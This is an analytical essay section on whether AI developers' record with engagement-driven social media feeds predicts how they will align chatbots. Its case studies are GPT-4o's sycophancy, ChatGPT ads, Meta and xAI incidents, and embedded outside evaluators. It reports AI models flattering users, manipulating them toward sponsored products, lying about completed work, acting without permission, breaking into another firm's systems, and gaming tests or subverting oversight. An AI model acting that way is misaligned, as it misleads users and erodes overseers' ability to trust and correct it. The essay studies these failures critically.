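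### Does more staff mean more willingness?

AI developers employ researchers who work only on alignment, and defenders of the industry sometimes say the field has thousands of them. Feeds seem never to have had a similar workforce. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full-time on aligning recommender systems with their users.

Such figures depend heavily on who counts as working on alignment. Vendrov and Nixon noted that if every engineer, analyst and designer who improved a recommender system was partly aligning it with users, then thousands of people were already doing so. The same ambiguity affects AI. Dai argues that alignment research at AI companies often turns into "product development in disguise". Training a chatbot to be helpful, harmless and honest makes it easier to sell, and Dai compares the method to the focus groups that companies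 have long used to design products. Dai finds it a bit too coincidental that the main directions of alignment research are so well suited to building better products.

The coincidence is less suspicious than Dai implies, because a technique can make a product both more pleasant and safer, as good brakes do for a car. Dai does not claim that these techniques will never prevent harm. But if most alignment staff work on problems that customers notice, their number shows only that companies will pay for alignment when it helps sell the product, which nobody disputes.

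Facebook's history also suggests that staff numbers are better evidence of a company's ability to align its systems than of its willingness to do so when it would lose something it values. Its staff had a tested remedy for reshares, but Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of interactions. More researchers would have made Facebook more likely to find a remedy that reduced interactions less, but they would not have had the authority to make it adopt one that reduced them substantially.

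### A worked example

These differences affect how much weight we should give a company's record with feeds, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose there are only two types of company. A profit-first company aligns its systems with users and society only when doing so is profitable. A public-spirited company does so even when it reduces its profits. Before seeing any evidence, we think a given company is equally likely to be either type.

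Suppose that 90% of profit-first companies would leave a misaligned feed alone, as would 30% of public-spirited ones, some of them because they were slow or confused. Out of 100 companies of each type, 90 profit-first companies and 30 public-spirited ones would leave their feeds misaligned. If we know only that a company did so, the chance that it is profit-first is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

To forecast conduct with AI, we assume that a public-spirited company would align its AI with a probability of 0.9. If alignment is rarely profitable, a profit-first company might do so with a probability of only 0.2. The overall chance of alignment is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 before we consider the feed record, and 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375 afterwards. But if alignment is usually profitable, and a profit-first company would align its AI with a probability of 0.8, the company's character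 hardly matters, and the overall chance falls only from 0.85 to 0.825.

The example assumes that companies could have fixed their feeds. If fixing them was hard, many public-spirited companies would have failed too. Suppose 75% of them would have left a bad feed in place, instead of 30%. The chance that a company with a bad record is profit-first is then 90 out of 165, or about 55%, so we have learned very little about the company, and we would have learned nothing if no company could have fixed its feed.

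If a company has no feed, another company's bad feed is still evidence about it, but weaker evidence than a bad feed of its own would be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all companies in the industry are of the same type, because they face the same pressures, and a 50% chance that each company's type is independent of the others'. Another company's bad feed then raises the probability that this one is profit-first from 50% to 62.5%, while a bad feed of its own would raise it to 75%.

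| Assumptions | Chance of aligned AI before the feed record | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment rarely pays | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| Alignment usually pays | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| Alignment rarely pays, and feeds were hard to fix | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Alignment rarely pays, and the bad feed was another company's | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Real companies do not divide neatly into types. YouTube, for example, accepted a small, temporary loss of viewing time but might have refused a large, permanent one. The assumption that a bad record is three times as likely from a profit-first company is probably too harsh for the years before language models made feeds easier to fix. It fits Facebook's 2020 decision about reshares better, because a remedy already existed.

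A second and third bad feed also add less evidence about the industry than the first, because the companies competed for the same advertisers and used much the same method of ranking. If three companies' records were independent, and each was three times as likely in a profit-first industry as in any other, they would multiply the odds that the industry is profit-first by 27 and raise the probability from 50% to 96%.

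### Which kind of alignment the record concerns

Developer alignment is usually profitable, at least for faults that a company can see, so the feed record barely changes the forecast for it. User alignment is sometimes profitable. People may abandon a system that serves them badly, but they also return to things they regret, and the feed record is evidence of what companies do when that happens.

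Companies profit least often from social alignment, because many of the people it protects are not customers. It can also fail when every customer is content. Jonker (2023), in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, uses the term more narrowly than Korinek and Balwit, for AI's effect on how people cooperate, and argues that machines can damage cooperation while doing what their users want. In Chicago's trading pits, traders had to deal with each other face to face, so reputation and favours mattered. Electronic markets let anyone trade, but with strangers, and algorithms now account for about half of the trading on American exchanges. Jonker conjectures from this that automation tends to replace close working relationships with impersonal ones. An AI system trained on the judgements of a narrow group of people might similarly make that group's values seem more legitimate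 than others'.

Harms like these are more like the alleged harms of feeds than like a machine escaping control. They build up slowly, depend on how millions of people respond, and are hard to trace to one company. Jonker says that the effect of AI on political cooperation through social media has already blindsided us, so a company may fail at social alignment without choosing to. But Facebook kept some of its ranking rules after its own staff had traced harm to them, and it is hard to see why the makers of powerful AI would act faster on such harm unless they had more to lose from it.

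A company's conduct with feeds is only partly informative about the risk that powerful AI escapes its developer's control. The developer wants to prevent this, and feeds give no reason to doubt that. But how much it spends on prevention, beyond what protects the company itself, depends on its concern for other people, and its record with feeds is relevant to that.

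## Are AI chatbots being tuned for engagement as feeds were?

Chatbots are the closest thing to a direct test of premise 4. They reach the same public as feeds, and their makers are under similar pressure to grow. Chatbots can keep people coming back through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, much as feeds can by provoking people. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI in April 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertising.

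### The flattering update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models to give answers that score highly on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves, much as X's weights shape its feed.

The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

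An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal for users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- Honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

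The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. When w is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. When w is 0.4, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72. Training can therefore produce a model that flatters users even if nobody wants one.

Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these experts' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

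OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. That week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account on 2 May, it also promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

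### What OpenAI was measuring

Neither account mentions the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week, which had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports this based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

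The investigation also casts doubt on OpenAI's account of what it knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague feeling. OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

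OpenAI's choice to release HH closely resembles the decisions that shaped feeds. A short test showed that people liked the product and came back to it, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than a judgement it could not easily put into numbers. But OpenAI began withdrawing HH within five days of starting to release it, while Facebook took three years to stop rewarding "angry" reactions.

However, OpenAI did not fully correct the fault. It went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding, and OpenAI was not willing to give these up for better alignment. The tradeoff here was with capability rather than advertising revenue. OpenAI acted within days on flattery that users were mocking in public, but left a milder form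 in place for months.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

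In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI still wanted more engagement after the sycophancy episode, but not that the company made ChatGPT less safe to get it. Its October update was meant to help the model recognise people in distress. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them.

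Wong's defence is reasonable but incomplete, because people return to flattery as well as to useful tools. OpenAI had some reason to worry about heavy use. It and researchers at MIT had followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the finding doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them.

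The same caution applies to the Times's finding that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Several families have sued. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes any who would have had them anyway.

### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and ads a "last resort", according to Inc. Less than two years later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test them. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

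- **Mission alignment:** ads exist to make AI more widely accessible.
- **Answer independence:** ads do not influence answers, and they are labelled and kept separate.
- **Conversation privacy:** advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalisation or pay for a version without ads.
- **Long-term value:** "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and trust comes before revenue.

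Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports an earlier post in which OpenAI said it wanted people to use ChatGPT only when it was helpful. A sceptical column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) predicted that in the short term OpenAI would honour its promises to keep ads separate and data private, but that its promise about time spent would be harder to maintain.

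That promise also covers only time spent, which is just one kind of engagement. A company can keep it while trying to increase the number of people who return each day. OpenAI's October 2025 goal for daily users would have been compatible with the principle it published three months later.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free version and on Go, which costs $8 a month. It matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their response to earlier ads. Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day.

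Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI that week, after two years researching how it built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, she wrote that she did not consider ads immoral and expected the first ones to follow the principles. She worried about later ones because OpenAI was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, she wrote, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She warned that ads built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood.

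Hitzig cited Facebook as a precedent. It once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig attributed this to gradual pressure from advertising.

Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Business customers who use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge that subsidises everyone else. A board that includes users' representatives could have binding authority over which conversations a company may use for ads. An independent trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. The surcharge would reduce a company's need for ad revenue, while the other two would limit what the company could do to increase that revenue.

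Her argument about incentives is stronger than her evidence that OpenAI's principles had begun to erode. She wrote that OpenAI was already optimising for daily users, probably by encouraging the model to flatter them. The Times investigation showed that OpenAI chose a version that brought people back, despite warnings that it flattered them, but not that OpenAI had set out to make the model flatter people for that purpose. This happened about nine months before the first ad, so advertising cannot fully explain OpenAI's interest in engagement.

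### What happened to the ad principles?

The ad business passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. By the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the figure at $1 billion, with ads available in over 40 countries. OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). An AdExchanger headline about the company's first appearance at the Cannes advertising festival quoted it as "clearly in the advertising business now".

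OpenAI relaxed some of its ad rules as it grew. In January it had said that, during the test, ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Accepting an ad for a health product is different from placing it beside a conversation about someone's illness, so this is not quite a broken promise. OpenAI had also said it would expand as its safeguards matured, though it decides for itself when they are mature enough.

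The separation between ads and answers has also become harder for users to notice, though OpenAI still formally maintains it. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected American advertisers. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the business and follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers". The label should help, but the user is still telling an advertiser's chatbot what matters to her, inside an app she may trust for impartial advice.

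In October, OpenAI introduced a visual ad format and took more control over advertisers' material. It may now alter headlines, resize images, change the page an ad links to and translate text, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* that these changes are on by default, though advertisers can opt out. They affect the ads, not ChatGPT's answers, so they don't breach the principles. Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* how a language model also interprets what a user wants over several messages and runs the auction for the ad space.

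In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for outcomes such as purchases, which gives OpenAI a somewhat different temptation from Facebook's. An hour of idle chat is worth little to an advertiser compared with a few minutes spent choosing a mattress, and an OpenAI executive told AdExchanger that around 20% of users' questions have direct commercial intent. Ads appear far more often in some conversations than in others, reaching 47% of chats about video games in data on American desktop users (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). OpenAI could therefore gain more by steering people towards shopping than by keeping them talking. A promise not to optimise for time spent would not prevent that, so users depend on the promise that ads do not influence answers.

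Another developer's model, or a future version of ChatGPT, might not make that separation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, in which 23 leading models acted as assistants for an operator that gently nudged them towards sponsored products. Most did what the operator wanted at the user's expense, recommending a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The later paper reports that users of twelve models could defeat such recommendations with a thirty-token request for a table. That is encouraging, but users first have to suspect that the recommendation is biased.

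Outsiders can study ChatGPT's ads, which are visible and labelled. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines on a large scale who sees them on the free and low-cost versions. However, the weights used in ChatGPT's training are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that revenue doesn't influence them. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it chose those measures and has not published enough for others to test them.

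So far, OpenAI has had little advertising revenue to protect. $1 billion a year is at most about $1 for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users, compared with $96 a year for a Go subscription. The 2030 goal is a hundred times the August figure. OpenAI kept the principles through the first ten months, which is some evidence of good faith, but Hitzig was predicting what would happen once the company depended on the money.

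### Meta and xAI

Meta has decades of experience with advertising and has its own chatbot. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of internal Meta guidelines for staff that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. It confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples in the passages were wrong and inconsistent with its policies. Later that month, it said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

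Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the meetings, that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that report. If the report is accurate, Zuckerberg, who had limited what Facebook would give up to restrict reshares, also pushed for more engaging chatbots at some risk to users. The written rules are better evidence than the anonymous accounts, because Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta fixed the rules quickly once Reuters asked about them, which suggests that it could easily have fixed them earlier and that they were not a technical failure.

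An instruction to be engaging contributed directly to a failure at xAI. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised and traced the episode to a change, live for about 16 hours, that had restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone of users' posts and keep its replies engaging. xAI said that Grok had disregarded its core values to follow these instructions, which the company removed. The posts embarrassed xAI and probably served nobody's commercial interest, so this looks like a failure of developer alignment as well as user alignment.

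A few days later, xAI launched animated companions for Grok. Talking to one character could raise her affection for the user, and higher affection unlocked more sexual behaviour. xAI deliberately rewarded users for continuing to talk, with a system like those that games use to bring players back, so there is little need to infer the company's motive from training data.

Around New Year 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which may have made abusers easier to identify but left the function available to people who paid. Several days later, after regulators in several countries had begun to act, xAI blocked such edits of real people for everyone.

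Meta and xAI therefore fit premise 4 better than OpenAI does. Both had run feeds, and both released chatbots with features that made them more engaging to users' detriment. They responded to problems with these features faster than Facebook had responded to faults in its ranking, but mostly after public exposure. Two companies are too few to show that running a feed caused this behaviour, especially since Musk and Zuckerberg may be more willing to take risks than other chief executives.

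### Do other chatbots flatter people too?

Companies that don't sell ads also make sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al.) tested 11 leading models from several developers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

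Because people rated flattery highly, any company that relies on users' ratings could repeat OpenAI's mistake. A model that encourages a user to abandon a friendship may also harm the friend, who never used it. The company's metrics improve even though user alignment and social alignment both get worse.

*DarkBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, tested more directly for attempts to retain users. It used 660 prompts on 14 models from five companies, with other language models judging the answers. Its user retention category covered attempts to build a false sense of friendship. Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of the relevant conversations, more than any other model, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates of manipulative behaviour overall. This fits the idea that a company's source of revenue shapes how its models behave, since Meta depends on advertising and Anthropic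 does not. But the Llama model tested was a public download, not the version in Meta's apps, and all five companies have since replaced the models tested.

### Who pays for the chatbot?

The main developers depend on users' attention to very different degrees. The table uses the most recent figures for Meta and OpenAI, Alphabet's 2025 accounts, and Anthropic's statements about its customers.

| Company | Share of revenue from advertising | Use of chatbots for ads |
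|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 98% | Uses people's chats with its AI to personalise ads |
| Alphabet (Google) | Roughly three quarters | Shows ads in the AI answers in its search engine |
| OpenAI | At most about 5% in August 2026 | Shows ads to users of ChatGPT's free and Go versions |
| Anthropic | None, with about 80% from business customers | Says it will never run ads in Claude |

OpenAI's share is an upper estimate. Its finance chief put its total annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and it has probably grown since. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 70% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, although only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid. Advertising changes OpenAI's financial calculation most for the other 95%, because every message from a free user who sees no ads costs the company money.

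*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google places ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI answers in its search engine. But Google had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). xAI also had X's advertising business, and Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's answers.

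Subscriptions weaken the motive to hold people's attention in one respect. Someone who pays a flat fee and chats all day costs the company more in computing than someone who gets an answer and leaves, whereas another hour of scrolling costs a feed company almost nothing. This difference is shrinking because running a model of a given quality has become much cheaper, as *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes. The paper uses a mathematical model of companies that offer both ads and subscriptions, and finds that ads can give more people a useful service while leaving others worse off, including subscribers who see no ads.

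But subscriptions can also reward dependence, because a lonely person who cannot bear to cancel is a profitable subscriber. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, once used OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Such use had alarmed Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI. She later told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". xAI also aimed its companions at paying users at first.

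Business customers have less use for flattery, because an employer wants working code and correct accounts. Anthropic depends on these customers, which probably gives it a reason to make Claude reliable at such tasks. But businesses' interests don't always match those of the people who talk to the chatbot. An airline may want its AI assistant to sell the more expensive flight, and the developer could satisfy the airline without aligning the assistant with the passenger.

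## Do reputation and customers lead AI developers to invest in safety?

The main commercial reply to premise 5 is that developers who neglect safety will lose money, whatever their executives think about the public good. A model that lies, ignores instructions or breaks things is a worse product. An airline may be happy for its AI assistant to steer passengers towards more expensive flights, but not for it to invent refunds or leak bookings. A business that rents a model can usually switch to a rival's far more easily than a person can move a circle of friends to another social network. A public failure also worries investors and drives away researchers, who can easily find other jobs.

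Reputation and customers can lead a company to invest in safety only if outsiders can see a fault, trace it to the company and switch to an alternative. When Musk bought Twitter, advertisers saw the posts around their adverts, knew whose site it was and could spend their budgets elsewhere. Twitter's advert prices fell sharply, though they later recovered.

Facebook's users had much less power over Meta. They could not see how the ranking had altered their feeds, they could rarely separate its effects from everything else in their lives, and leaving was hard because their friends were on Facebook. Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, after years of scandal. It might have earned more with a better reputation, but a company can evidently prosper with a bad one as long as its advertisers get what they pay for.

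Businesses that buy AI models are more like Twitter's advertisers than Facebook's users, so reputation should discipline AI developers better than it disciplined Meta. How much better depends largely on whether buyers can tell what is wrong with a model.

### Faults that customers can and cannot see

Customers notice rudeness and broken code at once, but they may never notice a rare deception. Suppose one fault spoils one task in 20, and the model lies about what it has done in one task in 100,000. A firm that gives the model 1,000 tasks will see the first fault about 50 times. It has about a 1% chance of encountering the lie, and may believe it. If the model handles 10 million tasks a day for all its users, the developer will have about 100 such lies a day in its records, and could discover the problem long before any customer does.

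Suppose also that either fault would cost the developer $1 billion in sales if it became widely known, and that the chance of it becoming widely known is 60% for the common fault and 1% for the lie. The expected losses are then $600 million for the common fault and $10 million for the lie. A developer that cared only about sales would pay $50 million to fix the common fault but not the lie, even if the lie could do far more damage.

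Independent testers can look for what customers miss, but testing a finished model leaves gaps. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, lists several in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious harm inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Cotra points out a similar problem for developers in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026): it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment benchmarks is safer or has only learned in training to game them.

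Some hidden faults come out anyway. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI only learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly. An embarrassing public failure like this should prompt a developer to act, and in this case it did. But if OpenAI took a week to notice a break-in at another company, its customers are unlikely to notice subtler misconduct.

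### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse at telling users the truth about what it had done. It was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

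After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when users liked the product. It kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them.

Zeff describes OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI gave up a more capable product while rivals were competing for the same customers, but its commercial loss was probably modest. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned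 for their upgrade.

Many customers would also have discovered these faults. A business that gives an agent access to its files cares a great deal whether the agent asks before changing them and reports truthfully afterwards. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product to improve developer alignment and user alignment, but weaker evidence that it will do so to fix faults that hurt only outsiders. Part of OpenAI's complaint was also that the model had regressed. If a model only has to be as honest as its predecessor, a fault that both share won't delay its release.

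OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of concern for people who are not its customers. In early August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A model that can break into computer systems endangers everyone who relies on them. But another incident like the one at Hugging Face would also have been very bad for OpenAI, which was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

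Anthropic was also preparing to go public, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company at first insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The same concern for reputation can evidently lead one company to announce a pause and another to say it doesn't need one. By late September, though, both companies had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents, according to Cotra.

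OpenAI's motives are less clear for indefinitely shelving "adult mode", a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT, in March 2026. It said it wanted to study the long-term effects of intimate chats first, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). That was more cautious than xAI had been with its flirtatious companions. But Newser also describes adult mode as one of several "side quests" OpenAI had dropped, so the company may have wanted to concentrate on its main business.

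### Letting assessors inside

The reputation argument is weakest on faults that customers cannot see, but assessors who work inside a company could tell the public about them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. The law required neither promise, and Altman seems to have acted because OpenAI would have looked worse than its rival if he hadn't. The government may also have contributed, since both companies had made commitments about outside evaluation under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

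Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The company said it could not veto METR's reports, but could require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how Anthropic builds its models.

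METR's first major report from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November, and OpenAI announced its own programme eleven days later, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's work for the Anthropic report with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The figures on METR's staffing and interviews come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

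| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar faults |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
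| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the developer may keep out | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor may disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |

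In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the report, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR began this work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. If Anthropic applies the narrower terms from now on, later reports should contain more evidence.

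British MPs asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered in a letter on 4 December that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the full report, though she accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The secrecy may well prevent rivals from speeding up, but it also stops MPs from judging for themselves whether METR was right.

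METR (2026) has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public, concluding in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things. METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let its assessors publish unwelcome findings, which Meta did not do with Project Mercury.

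The writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small to check a company of Anthropic's size and too close to it socially, since METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, make the suspicion of a cosy arrangement less plausible. The point about authority still stands, and it undermines Anthropic's comparison with banking, because a bank cannot revoke its examiners' authority.

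OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access on terms they have yet to settle, so it is too soon to be sure whether OpenAI will keep the pledge.

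The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Some of the worst faults may appear in models that only the developer's staff use, and customers will not hear about them from Transluce. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question executives. Apollo Research has somewhat better terms in one respect. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months on subjects that include whether models try to subvert human control during internal use.

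Google and Meta, which both run feeds, have also let outsiders assess the AI agents used inside their companies. They took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment that METR describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Meta's participation is slight evidence against the idea that a company with a bad record on feeds will treat AI the same way.

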